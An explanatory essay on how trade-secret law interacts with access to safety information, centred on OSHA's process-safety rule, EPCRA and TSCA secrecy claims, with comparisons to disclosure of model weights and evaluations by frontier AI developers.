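# Trade Secrets and Access to Safety Information: From Chemical Plants to AI Developers

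## What a trade secret is, and who asks to see one

A trade secret is information that a business keeps to itself and that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. It can be a recipe, the temperature at which a reactor gives its best yield, or the billions of learned numbers that make up an AI model. A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for a fixed number of years in exchange for publishing the invention. The holder of a trade secret publishes nothing, but keeps the advantage only until competitors learn the secret.

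In dangerous industries, a trade secret is sometimes what a safety engineer needs to know. To judge whether a reactor might explode, an engineer needs its chemistry and temperature limits, which may be what the owner least wants a rival to learn. US regulators settled this conflict for chemical plants in 1992 with a workplace standard on process safety management (PSM), *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The standard applies to sites that hold large amounts of these chemicals (1,500 pounds of chlorine is enough, or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate). It requires fourteen safety practices, including a written analysis of how each process could go wrong, an investigation after every catastrophic release or near miss, and an audit at least every three years. Employers must give the people who do this work the information they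 need, including trade secrets, but may require them to keep it confidential.

Companies that build the most capable AI models also hold secrets that are relevant to safety. What they show their own staff, outside testers and governments depends on a newer and patchier mix of laws, contracts and habits.

### The legal test

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), whose present wording comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets nearly the same test, but it lists actual secrecy as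 a separate condition, while the US law includes it in the condition about value.

To be a trade secret, information must be unknown to competitors, whatever the general public knows. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1985), a model law for the US states, gives the example of a method of casting metal. If every foundry uses the method, it is not a trade secret, even if hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of it.

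Reasonable measures are fairly ordinary, such as telling employees that a secret exists, limiting it to those who need it, and controlling who enters the plant. The commissioners cite a DuPont case in which someone in an aeroplane surveyed the layout of a plant under construction. Such a flight can be an improper way to learn a secret even if it is otherwise lawful, and courts do not expect owners to take extreme and costly precautions against such spying.

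Almost any kind of information can pass the test. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, part of an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, calls the definition "very broad". Congress listed formulas, designs, methods, procedures and computer code, among many other things. The commissioners add failed experiments, since a competitor who learned from long and expensive research that a process does not work would be spared the same expense. Even facts that an employee has only memorised may qualify under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*. EU lawmakers, however, exclude trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their jobs.

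In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025) says an AI developer's trade secrets could include training data, model architecture, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. The fact that a developer has achieved or is pursuing some capability could also be a trade secret, if the developer treats it as one and would lose its lead by revealing it. A method of safety testing could be one too. Hattingh imagines a new, highly efficient test that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. In that case, the developer might have grounds to withhold the whole procedure.

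Neither test has an exception for information about danger. In the U.S. Supreme Court pesticide case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), for example, Monsanto wanted to protect the health, safety and environmental data it had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. Both sides agreed that much of this data contained or related to trade secrets. The trade secrets and the hazard information (whatever a person needs to know to judge how a process or system could cause serious harm and whether the safeguards work) were largely the same documents.

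A company that calls something a trade secret is at first only making a claim. Hattingh points out that often nobody decides whether the claim is right until the parties argue it in court, and until then a firm has a strong incentive to treat doubtful cases as secret.

Trade secret law protects the owner only against misappropriation, which covers theft, bribery and breach of a duty of confidence. It does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, or from buying the product and taking it apart. It also gives the owner no general right to refuse questions from the state. The European Union directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. US legislatures can also compel disclosure, though the Constitution may require them to compensate the owner if disclosure destroys the secret.

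### Controlled disclosure and publication

Suppose a company makes an industrial adhesive. Its rivals run their reactors at 70 °C, but it has found that a certain additive lets it run at 91 °C and halve the production time. It has also found that at 97 °C the mixture starts to heat itself faster than the cooling system can cope with. The company gives both figures to an outside hazard analyst who has signed a confidentiality agreement, so she can judge whether the alarms and cooling are good enough for a margin of six degrees. Its rivals learn nothing, and the company keeps its trade secret. If it published the figures in a safety brochure on its website instead, its rivals could read them too, and the secret would be lost.

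Giving the figures to the analyst is *controlled disclosure*, in which the company shows secret information to named people who owe it a duty of confidence. The brochure is *publication*, which makes the information available to everyone, competitors included. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws describes "controlled disclosure to employees and licensees" as consistent with the secrecy that its model law requires. But the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in the Monsanto case that owners extinguish their property right if they reveal a secret to the public or to people with no duty to protect it. The value lies in exclusive access, so the owner loses it even if the data remain useful for other things.

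Publication also can't be undone. If the analyst breaks her promise and posts the figures, the company can sue her, but its rivals will keep running at 91 °C. EU lawmakers gave this as the reason for letting courts issue fast provisional orders before deciding a case. Each additional recipient therefore adds some risk, even if all of them have signed agreements. The threat of damages may not reassure the owner much, since a small testing organisation could hardly pay for the loss of a leading AI company's secrets.

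*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the risk that evaluators who review several AI companies will carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. AI companies also worry about their own former employees. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). By mid-July OpenAI was asking the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees, and Apple had just sued OpenAI over trade secrets too, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

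### What an AI developer has to show

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the transparency of such companies, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored as computer files, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. *Training details* are the facts about how the developer made the model: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the amount of computing power, the methods, and what the developer tried and abandoned.

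*Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The most important ones for safety test for risks of catastrophic harm. In the California law, these risks include expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers publish a document, the *safety framework*, that explains how they test for and manage such risks.

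How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the tester's access. Black-box access shows only the model's outputs, grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access includes all of them, including the weights. Testers also want to keep their test questions secret from the developer, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a joint project of Google and several testing and standards organisations, starts from the problem that both sides have secrets to protect.

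### Who asks

Four groups want to see this information, and they want it for different purposes.

| Who asks | At a chemical plant | At an AI developer | What they would do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Engineers, operators and their representatives | Researchers, safety teams, the managers who approve a release | Find hazards early, keep the system within its limits, object when a safeguard is missing |
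| Outside evaluators | Hired hazard analysts and auditors | Independent testing organisations and auditors, some government institutes | Check the company's conclusions by repeating its tests or running new ones |
| Regulators | Workplace-safety and environmental agencies | State offices such as California's Office of Emergency Services, the European Commission | Enforce the rules, compare companies, respond to incidents |
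| The public | Neighbours, journalists, academics | Users, journalists, academics | Decide what to accept or buy, look for errors that insiders missed, press for new laws |

A company can use controlled disclosure to share information with staff, evaluators and regulators, because it knows who they are and the law or a contract can bind them. It can inform the public only by publishing, which also gives the information to every competitor. One California law uses both routes. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks but may remove trade secrets from them. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

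The groups are not entirely separate. An evaluator who works at the developer for some weeks sees much of what its staff see. An employee who resigns may join a competitor the next month. A regulator may have to publish part of what it receives.

### Why companies keep secrets, and why others want them

The usual argument for secrecy is that it pays for research. According to the trial court's findings in the Monsanto case, developing a promising pesticide cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years and could take 14 to 22 years. The average company screened 20,000 chemicals for every one it brought to market. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data alone. A rival who could read the results for nothing would have had what the court called "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

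Legal protection can also make companies more willing to share. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the Supreme Court argued that without it, businesses would have to rely on expensive security measures of their own. According to the summary of the opinion in IPWatchdog's *The Inadequacy of Trade Secret Law* (2015), this would hurt smaller competitors most and discourage everyone from sharing information. This argument for protecting secrets also supports controlled disclosure. The hazard analyst gets her figures partly because the company could sue her if she leaked them.

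For AI, there is also a security argument for secrecy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that testers with deep access could learn how to get around a model's safeguards and which weaknesses its safety filters have. Such findings would help an attacker, so a developer could have good reason to withhold them even if it had no competitors.

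The case for access is that people who judge a hazard may need the secret itself rather than a summary. The analyst at the adhesive plant could have done little with a statement that the reactor runs "within safe limits". In AI, outsiders often have little more than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. It also finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. According to the report, this makes the systems harder for independent researchers to study.

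People disagree about how much transparency conflicts with protecting trade secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's law, argues that AI companies can still become more transparent without sacrificing security or trade secrets, because the technology and its norms are immature. The report presents this as a strong belief, not a measured result. The claim is easier to accept for controlled disclosure, which can inform an evaluator or a regulator without helping competitors, than for publication, which lets rivals copy the methods described in a safety case.

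## What the US process-safety rule says about trade secrets

The PSM standard handles trade secrets through controlled disclosure, set out in the three clauses of paragraph (p). The first two cover the people who do certain kinds of safety work and the confidentiality agreements they may have to sign. The third lets other employees and their representatives see trade secrets in the plant's safety documents if they follow a request procedure.

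Paragraph (b) of the standard (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*) defines a trade secret as confidential information that an employer uses in its business and that gives it a chance of an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. Unlike the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, this definition may leave out failed experiments, since it is not obvious that an employer "uses" them. The difference hardly matters for the people who do the safety work, because the employer must give them the information whether or not it is a trade secret.

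### From Bhopal to the final rule

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, investigated American companies that made or used the same chemical. It found that its standards dealt mostly with routine exposure and did not cover precautions against large accidental releases. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which contains the final rule and a preamble explaining it, lists several later accidents. A release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985. Accidents killed 24 people at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989 and 17 at ARCO Chemical in July 1990.

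OSHA proposed a standard that same July. In November, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which ordered the agency to issue one and listed fourteen things it had to require of employers. One requirement was that employers consult employees and their representatives about hazard assessments and accident prevention, and give them access to the records. Congress included no trade secret exception in that requirement.

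The proposal had no trade-secret paragraph, and companies objected. The Chemical Manufacturers Association pointed out that many of the documents employers would have to write could contain trade secrets, and that OSHA might make those documents public if its inspectors collected them. ARCO Chemical worried about employers' competitive position and asked for a broad definition of a trade secret. The United Steelworkers union wanted a narrower definition and drafted its own trade-secret section.

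Other commenters suggested that OSHA reuse the procedures in its Hazard Communication standard, which requires employers to tell workers about the chemicals they handle. The Steelworkers union had already challenged the original 1983 version of that standard in court. In May 1985, a federal appeals court upheld most of it but sent the trade-secret definition and the provisions on employees' access to secrets back to OSHA. OSHA (1985) revised both later that year.

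In 1992 OSHA adopted the Hazard Communication standard's definition of a trade secret, which employers already knew. OSHA wrote that the standard's existing procedures would arguably have been enough, but that some people might read them as covering only the identity of chemicals. A hazard analyst also needs to know about temperatures, quantities and equipment, so OSHA wrote a separate clause for the people who carry out the safety work.

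OSHA did not expect the clause to harm companies much, because it believed there were "relatively few bona fide trade secrets" in the information that the standard requires employers to gather. It gave no count, and even if such secrets are rare across the industry, disclosure could still seriously harm a company whose whole business depends on one unusual process. But if OSHA was right, most employers who cite secrecy to withhold safety documents have a weak claim.

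### The people an employer must inform

Paragraph (p)(1) applies to people with six functions:

- compiling the process safety information
- helping to develop the process hazard analysis
- developing the operating procedures
- investigating incidents
- emergency planning and response
- auditing the plant's compliance with the standard

Employers must make "all information necessary to comply with the section" available to them, "without regard to possible trade secret status of such information".

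Most of the rule's other requirements draw on the process safety information, nearly all of which would interest a competitor. According to eCFR, this information must include the chemistry of the process, the largest quantity of chemicals the employer intends to hold, the safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure and composition, and an evaluation of what happens outside those limits. For processes built after May 1992, the employer must also include material and energy balances, which account for everything that goes into a process and comes out of it.

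The employer must finish this compilation before the hazard analysis starts. A team then works through the process using a recognised method, such as asking "what if" questions or tracing how each component could fail. It must consider earlier incidents, human factors and the failure of safeguards. Operators learn from operating procedures, which must be consistent with the same compilation. If the employer leaves out the true temperature limit because it is a trade secret, the team may approve an alarm set too high, and the operators may learn the wrong limit.

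OSHA gave much the same reason for the clause. It doubted that a hazard analysis or an audit would be much use if an employer withheld or delayed some of the information needed for it. An incident investigation has to start within 48 hours, and a delay could be nearly as harmful as a refusal because investigators who spend the first two weeks negotiating over a formula may lose evidence.

Access to trade secrets under (p)(1) depends on a person's role in the safety work. The employer must give the necessary secrets to anyone who helps with the hazard analysis, including an outside consultant or a junior operator. A vice-president with no part in the safety work is not entitled to them under this clause.

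The clause also requires the employer to make the information available without waiting for a request. This matters because an analyst can't ask for information she doesn't know exists. If the documents omit an unusual ingredient in a reactor, she may assume the process is the ordinary one.

Under (p)(1), the employer has to share the information with these people whether or not it is a trade secret. This also means nobody has to settle whether the employer's claim of secrecy is justified, and the employer gains nothing by treating doubtful cases as secret.

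The list leaves out operators in training, contractors, maintenance workers, the people who review a new plant before start-up and those who assess proposed changes to a process. Other paragraphs entitle some of them to information, but without the words about trade-secret status. Leaving out the people who assess changes seems odd, because someone judging whether a new raw material is safe needs the chemistry as much as the original analyst did. In practice, (p)(1) probably covers many of these people indirectly. If a change affects the process safety information, the employer must update it, and whoever updates it is compiling that information.

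### Confidentiality agreements

Paragraph (p)(2) lets employers require the people covered by (p)(1) to sign confidentiality agreements of the kind described in the Hazard Communication standard. A company may choose not to, for example because it thinks its engineers' employment contracts already protect it.

A confidentiality agreement limits what recipients may do with a trade secret, but it does not give the employer grounds to withhold the secret from them. OSHA described such agreements as one of the reasonable steps an employer may take to prevent disclosure to unauthorised outsiders.

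At a large plant, the six functions may involve dozens of people, including consultants who also work for rivals. Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by choosing carefully who does the work and giving each person only the information their job requires. OSHA accepted the remaining risk because otherwise people could certify a process as safe without knowing what was in it.

Paragraph (p) does not specify what happens when someone refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement. An employer could presumably find another consultant, but would have more trouble replacing the only operator who saw an accident.

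### Employees and their representatives

Paragraph (c)(3) requires employers to give employees and their representatives access to the hazard analyses and all other information that employers must develop under the standard. This right comes from the Clean Air Act Amendments, and it does not depend on whether a person's job involves safety. A forklift driver, or a union official the driver has chosen as a representative, can ask to read the hazard analysis of a reactor at the driver's plant.

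Paragraph (c)(3) does not exempt trade secrets, but (p)(3) adds conditions for access to them. Employees and their designated representatives "shall have access to trade secret information" in the hazard analysis and the other required documents, subject to twelve provisions of the Hazard Communication standard on requests, denials and appeals. The driver can read a hazard analysis that contains no trade secrets, but if it contains a secret formula, he must request the formula under those provisions.

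OSHA gave two reasons for treating employees in general differently from the people who do the safety work. Less specific information might sometimes be enough for the wider workforce, and it might sometimes be necessary to weigh their need to know against the employer's need to protect trade secrets. The distinction is reasonable, because a hazard analyst cannot do her job with an approximate temperature limit, but a worker who wants to know whether a nearby tank can explode may not need the exact figure.

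The Hazard Communication standard had a thirteenth provision, under which an employer never had to disclose "process or percentage of mixture information which is a trade secret". OSHA left it out of the process-safety rule because that rule entitles employees to certain process information, some of which may be secret. If OSHA had kept the provision, an employee might have learned the name of a secret ingredient, but never how much of it was in the reactor or at what temperature the company used it.

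During the rulemaking, unions and companies also argued over who should sit on the hazard-analysis and investigation teams. Several participants wanted a seat for an employee representative. Many others objected, saying that employers should choose members for their expertise. An Exxon witness argued that the duty to consult employees meant exchanging views with them before the analysis began and did not entitle them to places on the team. The Steelworkers said they wanted a voice in the work but were not asking for a veto.

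OSHA decided that a hazard-analysis team must include at least one employee with experience of the process, but that unions are not entitled to a seat. The participants argued mainly about expertise and the meaning of the new law, but the decision also affects who sees trade secrets. A team member receives them under (p)(1), while a union official outside the team has to use the request procedure.

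### A reactor with a secret catalyst

Suppose a company makes synthetic rubber with a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The catalyst's main ingredient is an alkylaluminium, one of a family of compounds that can catch fire in air and react violently with water. The plant holds 8,000 pounds of it, above the standard's 5,000-pound threshold.

Every manufacturer of this rubber uses something similar, but competitors do not know that this company adds 0.4 per cent of a particular metal salt, which raises the reactor's output by a third. The salt also makes the mixture start to decompose if it stands in a pipe for more than 40 minutes, giving off gas that can burst the pipe.

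| Person | What the employer must provide | Source of the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of the hazard-analysis team | The identity of the salt, the proportion, the decomposition data and the 40-minute limit | Paragraph (p)(1) |
| Contractor replacing a pump | A warning about fire, violent reaction with water and burst pipes, plus the relevant parts of the emergency plan | Paragraph (h) on contractors |
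| Operator | Procedures that give the 40-minute limit, the danger of exceeding it and what to do; the recipe only through the request procedure | Paragraphs (f) and (g) on procedures and training; (c)(3) and (p)(3) |
| Competitor | Nothing | None |

The team needs the recipe because it has to check the 40-minute figure. Its members might ask whether the company tested the mixture on a hot day, or whether 0.6 per cent of the salt would cut the safe time to ten minutes. They could not ask either question if the documents mentioned only a "proprietary additive". They don't need to know what the company pays for the salt or which customers buy the rubber, so the company can keep those facts secret.

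The pump contractor, who may work at a rival's plant next week, needs less information. He can replace the pump safely if he knows how to drain the pipe, what to keep away from it and how long he has. The company can therefore warn him of the danger without revealing the recipe. But he has to trust that the people who wrote the warning understood the chemistry, which is another reason for the hazard-analysis team to have the full recipe.

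These people's access to information changes with their roles. If the company puts the operator on the hazard-analysis team, it must give her whatever parts of the recipe the analysis requires, and she does not have to file a request. If the pipe bursts during the contractor's repair, the investigation team must include a contract employee, because the incident involved the contractor's work. That employee is then "involved in incident investigations", so the company must provide the information needed for the investigation, including the secret salt if it is relevant. The company may ask for a confidentiality agreement first.

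### What OSHA's inspectors may see

Paragraph (p)(1) does not mention government inspectors. OSHA gets access to a plant and its records through its general inspection powers under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which also imposes the duty to protect what inspectors learn.

Section 15 of the act, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (2025), covers any information the agency obtains in an inspection or proceeding that contains or "might reveal" a trade secret. Officials must treat this information as confidential, but they may share it with colleagues who help carry out the act and use it in a legal proceeding under the act if it is relevant. In such a proceeding, the Secretary of Labor, the review commission or the court must issue suitable orders to keep it confidential.

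OSHA cited this section in its answer to the Chemical Manufacturers Association. It added that federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and that the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records, excludes trade secrets. The rules are therefore stricter for inspectors, whose duty applies automatically and carries criminal penalties, than for a hired analyst, whose duty under (p)(2) depends on whether the employer asks for an agreement.

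### What the rule leaves to the employer

Neither paragraph (p) nor (c)(3) gives people who live near a plant a right to information. The position of local emergency planners is less certain. The non-binding guidance at the end of the standard lists them among the people who will need the compiled safety information, along with contractors, insurers and enforcement officials. Planners might argue that they are "involved in" emergency planning under (p)(1), although the paragraph that (p)(1) refers to concerns the employer's own plan for the plant.

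The employer is also the first to judge what information is "necessary". The standard limits this discretion by listing what the process safety information must contain. Process chemistry is on that list, so an employer cannot plausibly call it unnecessary.

Whether an employer must share information outside the list is more open to argument. Suppose the rubber company once tried a different salt, and the mixture exploded in the laboratory. The company could say the result is irrelevant because it never used that salt in the plant. An analyst would probably want to know about it, since the two salts may behave alike. No independent expert decides whether the result is relevant before the analysis goes ahead. OSHA can cite the employer afterwards. In 1992 it also promised to examine an employer's reasons for denying a legitimate request for a trade secret if someone complained, but people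 can complain only if they suspect that something is missing.

Employers also choose who does the safety work. A compliance audit needs at least one person knowledgeable in the process, who can be an employee, and the hazard-analysis team can consist entirely of employees. An outside expert whom the company has not brought into the work has no claim to the information under (p)(1), however well qualified.

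### Evidence from enforcement

The same approach applies in states that run their own workplace-safety programmes. According to OSHA's booklet *Process Safety Management*, those states must have standards at least as effective as the federal ones. Washington State's rule, *WAC 296-67-061*, for example, repeats paragraph (p) almost word for word.

It is hard to tell how often employers break this part of the standard. SAFTENG's website shows 344 citations under the PSM standard from 87 inspections between October 2023 and September 2024, with penalties of about $3.1 million. The figures are broken down by industry and do not show how many citations, if any, concerned trade secrets. *A Quick Review of Recent OSHA PSM Citations* (Schmoyer, 2019) reports 1,009 citations in 2016 and 653 in 2017. In both years inspectors most often cited the rules on maintaining equipment, followed by those on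 process safety information. A citation for incomplete safety information could mean that a company withheld a formula, never wrote the information down, or let it go out of date.

OSHA has also published many letters answering questions about the standard. The index, OSHA's *Standard Interpretations*, has 212 entries, with some letters listed more than once. None is filed under paragraph (p) or mentions trade secrets in its title. This fits OSHA's expectation that few real secrets would be at stake, but it would also fit if analysts and workers seldom found out that an employer had withheld something.

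OSHA does not blame secrecy for any of the accidents it lists as background to the standard. It justifies (p)(1) by arguing that people doing a hazard analysis cannot assess a reaction properly if they do not know what is reacting. The argument is strong, but OSHA did not back it with a count of accidents that better access would have prevented.

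## How chemical law tests a claim of secrecy

Paragraph (p)(1) of the process-safety rule gives the hazard analyst access to information whether or not it is a genuine secret. Nurses, fire departments, people who live near a plant and workers outside the safety team may also want that information. US law lets companies withhold some genuine secrets from these groups, so someone has to decide which claims of secrecy are valid.

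Three sets of rules cover most claims of secrecy about chemicals. OSHA's Hazard Communication standard covers disclosure to workers and the people who treat them. A 1986 emergency planning law covers disclosure to a plant's neighbours. The Toxic Substances Control Act covers what companies tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about industrial chemicals.

### Requests from workers and doctors

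A company that makes or imports a hazardous chemical must write a safety data sheet for it, and employers must keep the sheet where workers can read it on every shift. Section 3 of the sheet lists the ingredients. The current text of 29 CFR 1910.1200(i), as reproduced on the Interactive Learning Paradigms website, allows the company to leave a chemical's identity and exact concentration out of that section if it can support its claim that they are trade secrets. The company must state on the sheet that it has withheld this information, and it must still describe the chemical's properties and effects. Other sections of the sheet cover first aid, fire-fighting, safe handling and protective equipment.

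Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024) shows that companies used to be able to leave out the concentration altogether, but must now give the narrowest of thirteen prescribed ranges that fits. If the rubber manufacturer in the earlier example sold its catalyst, the sheet would give the secret salt as "0.1% to 1%" instead of 0.4 per cent. A doctor could tell from this whether the salt was a trace or a main ingredient, but a rival would still have to work out the exact proportion. OSHA said in *Department of Labor announces final rule updating the Hazard Communication Standard* (2024) that it wanted workers and first responders to be able to react more quickly in an emergency. Companies that make mixtures have until 19 November 2027 to comply, so many sheets may still give no range.

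In a medical emergency, the company must reveal the secret immediately if the doctor or other licensed professional treating the patient decides that treatment requires it. The company can ask for a statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards.

Outside emergencies, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Request.** A worker, a worker's representative or a health professional who serves exposed workers writes to the company. The request must describe at least one of seven occupational health needs, such as measuring exposure or choosing protective equipment. It must also explain why information about the chemical's effects, and about how to control, monitor and treat exposure, would not be enough. The person must describe how they will protect the secret and agree in writing to use it only for the stated need.
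2. **Answer.** The company discloses the secret or refuses in writing within 30 days. A refusal must include evidence that the information is a trade secret, give specific reasons and explain how other information could meet the need.
3. **Referral.** The person may send the request and the refusal to OSHA. The agency considers whether the company has supported its claim, whether the need is real and whether the person can keep the information confidential. The standard sets no deadline for this.
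4. **Citation.** OSHA can cite the company if the secret is not genuine. It can also do so if the secret is genuine but the person needs it, has signed an agreement and can protect it. The company may contest the citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, where a judge can examine the documents in private.

A company can therefore prove that it has a real trade secret and still have to disclose it. If the company shows that a confidentiality agreement would not protect the secret well enough, OSHA can add further conditions. OSHA itself can always demand the information.

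The procedure is demanding for the worker, who must explain, without knowing what the substance is, why only its name would be enough. It is also slow, because a company that contests a citation can keep withholding the information until the case ends.

A forklift driver who wants to see a secret formula in his plant's hazard analysis has to use the same procedure. It suits him less well than it does a nurse, because the seven needs that can justify a request all concern exposure and health. To find out whether a tank might explode, he would probably have to say that he is assessing the hazards of chemicals to which employees will be exposed.

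### Petitions from the public

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, less than two years after the Bhopal leak. The law requires plants to report the hazardous chemicals they hold or release to government bodies, including state and local emergency planners and fire departments. Under Section 322, a company may withhold only a chemical's specific identity from these reports, and it must give the chemical's general class instead (U.S. Code). The rubber company could write "alkylaluminium", for example, rather than name the exact compound. Companies can't make trade secret claims in the notices they must send after an emergency release, according to EPA guidance (2022).

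To keep the name secret, a company must show four things:

- It has told only its employees, government officials, local emergency planners and people bound by confidentiality agreements, and it takes reasonable measures to protect the information.
- No other federal or state law requires it to make the information public.
- Disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position.
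- Competitors could not readily identify the chemical by reverse engineering.

The company must file its substantiation (the reasons and evidence for the claim) with the report. EPA's rules, in eCFR's *Trade Secrecy Claims for Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Information* (1988), list the questions it must answer. They include whether any patent or publication links the company to the chemical, how a competitor could work out the company's use of the chemical from the rest of the form, and what affects the cost of identifying the chemical by analysing the product or waste. An owner, operator or senior official must sign. EPA receives a complete version and a redacted one, while state and local bodies receive only the redacted one. If the company gives the chemical's name to any of these bodies without making a claim, the name is no longer a trade secret under these rules.

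EPA then keeps the name confidential unless it decides otherwise, which it usually does only after someone complains. Anyone may petition for disclosure. Petitioners must identify themselves, the company and the chemical, and attach a copy of the filing, but they don't have to say why they want to know.

| What happens after a petition | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| EPA decides whether the company's answers, if true, would justify secrecy | 30 days from the petition |
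| If they would, the company may send evidence that they are true | 30 days from EPA's notice |
| If they would not, the company may appeal to EPA's General Counsel or, for good cause, add to its answers | 30 days from EPA's notice |
| EPA decides whether the chemical's identity is a trade secret, including any appeal within the agency | Nine months from the petition |
| The losing side may go to a federal district court | 30 days from notice of the final decision |

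The first step takes EPA little work because it can reject a weak claim just by reading it, before investigating any facts. A company needs good cause to add material later, and it has good cause only if it could not have known the facts earlier, if EPA had not asked for them, or if it left them out by an honest mistake. Without this limit, companies could file a few vague sentences and write a proper justification only when someone challenged the claim.

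Neighbours can get some hazard information without winning a petition. When a company withholds the name of a hazardous chemical, the state's governor or emergency response commission must identify the chemical's harmful health effects and tell anyone who asks. EPA has this duty for toxic chemicals in its public database of releases. A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency can get the chemical's name immediately, as under the OSHA standard.

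A company could submit a poor substantiation and keep a chemical's name secret indefinitely unless someone petitions EPA to review the claim or EPA reviews it on its own initiative.

### Health studies and the duty to justify secrecy

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), companies send EPA test results, production volumes and other information about industrial chemicals. Section 14 of the act generally forbids EPA to release confidential business information, which includes trade secrets. But it does not protect health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market, or of chemicals for which the act requires testing or notice to EPA. EPA may not refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for such a study on the ground that it is commercially confidential.

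The definition of a study, as quoted in EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*, covers any study of any effect of a chemical on health or the environment, including the underlying information and studies of workers' exposure. Even inside a study, information that discloses how a company makes or processes a chemical stays protected, as do the proportions of a mixture. If the rubber company had tested whether its salt damages the lungs, EPA could release the results but not the figure of 0.4 per cent.

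EPA and industry have disagreed about whether the chemical's name can be kept confidential. EPA's regulations treat the name as part of the study. An article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2018) argues that Congress meant EPA to protect confidential names while giving the public the information it needs to evaluate the studies. That might work for a reader who only wants to check the statistics, but it would not help a worker who reads that an unnamed substance damages the lungs and wants to know whether it is the one in his workshop.

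Industry also argues that health and safety studies are expensive to produce. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) make this point and say access to the studies should be commensurate with the intellectual property interests they reflect. Monsanto raised the same concern about free riders over its pesticide data. This concern is a stronger reason to stop rivals from using a study without paying than to stop the public from reading it.

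For a long time, companies rarely had to justify their secrecy claims under TSCA. In 1994 EPA proposed requiring companies to substantiate many claims when they made them, rather than only when someone requested the information, and to renew claims or let them lapse. Industry strongly opposed the proposal and EPA never finalised it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. Congress put both ideas into law in June 2016.

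A company must now make its claim when it submits the information. It has to state that it protects the information and that no other federal law requires publication. It must also state that it has reasonable grounds to expect substantial competitive harm from disclosure and to believe that rivals could not readily reverse-engineer the secret. A company official must certify that the statement and the substantiation are true. EPA asks for specific facts and warns in its guidance that "bare assertions" of lost competitive advantage or financial loss are not enough.

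EPA has 90 days to decide whether to accept a secrecy claim. It must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical that is already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. To meet the one-quarter requirement, it reviews every fourth submission that contains such a claim. If EPA rejects a claim, it must give written reasons and normally wait 30 days before releasing the information. The company can sue during that time, and EPA generally can't release the information until the court rules.

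Congress exempted seven kinds of information from routine substantiation and review, including manufacturing processes, the full composition of mixtures, production volumes, and the identity of a chemical not yet on the market. Companies seem to have good reason to protect most of this information, so checking each claim might waste effort. But the exemption makes TSCA's checks weakest for process details and mixture proportions, the secrets that matter most under the process-safety rule.

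Even when a claim of secrecy is valid, EPA must disclose the information if it decides that this is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider the cost. It usually gives the company 15 days' notice, but need not if the harm is imminent and substantial. In an emergency, people such as doctors, poison-control staff and firefighters can also obtain protected information and complete any paperwork later. Anyone who receives secrets under section 14 and knowingly discloses them to someone not entitled to them can go to prison for up to a year, although medical staff may tell patients what they need to know for treatment.

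### Claims that expire

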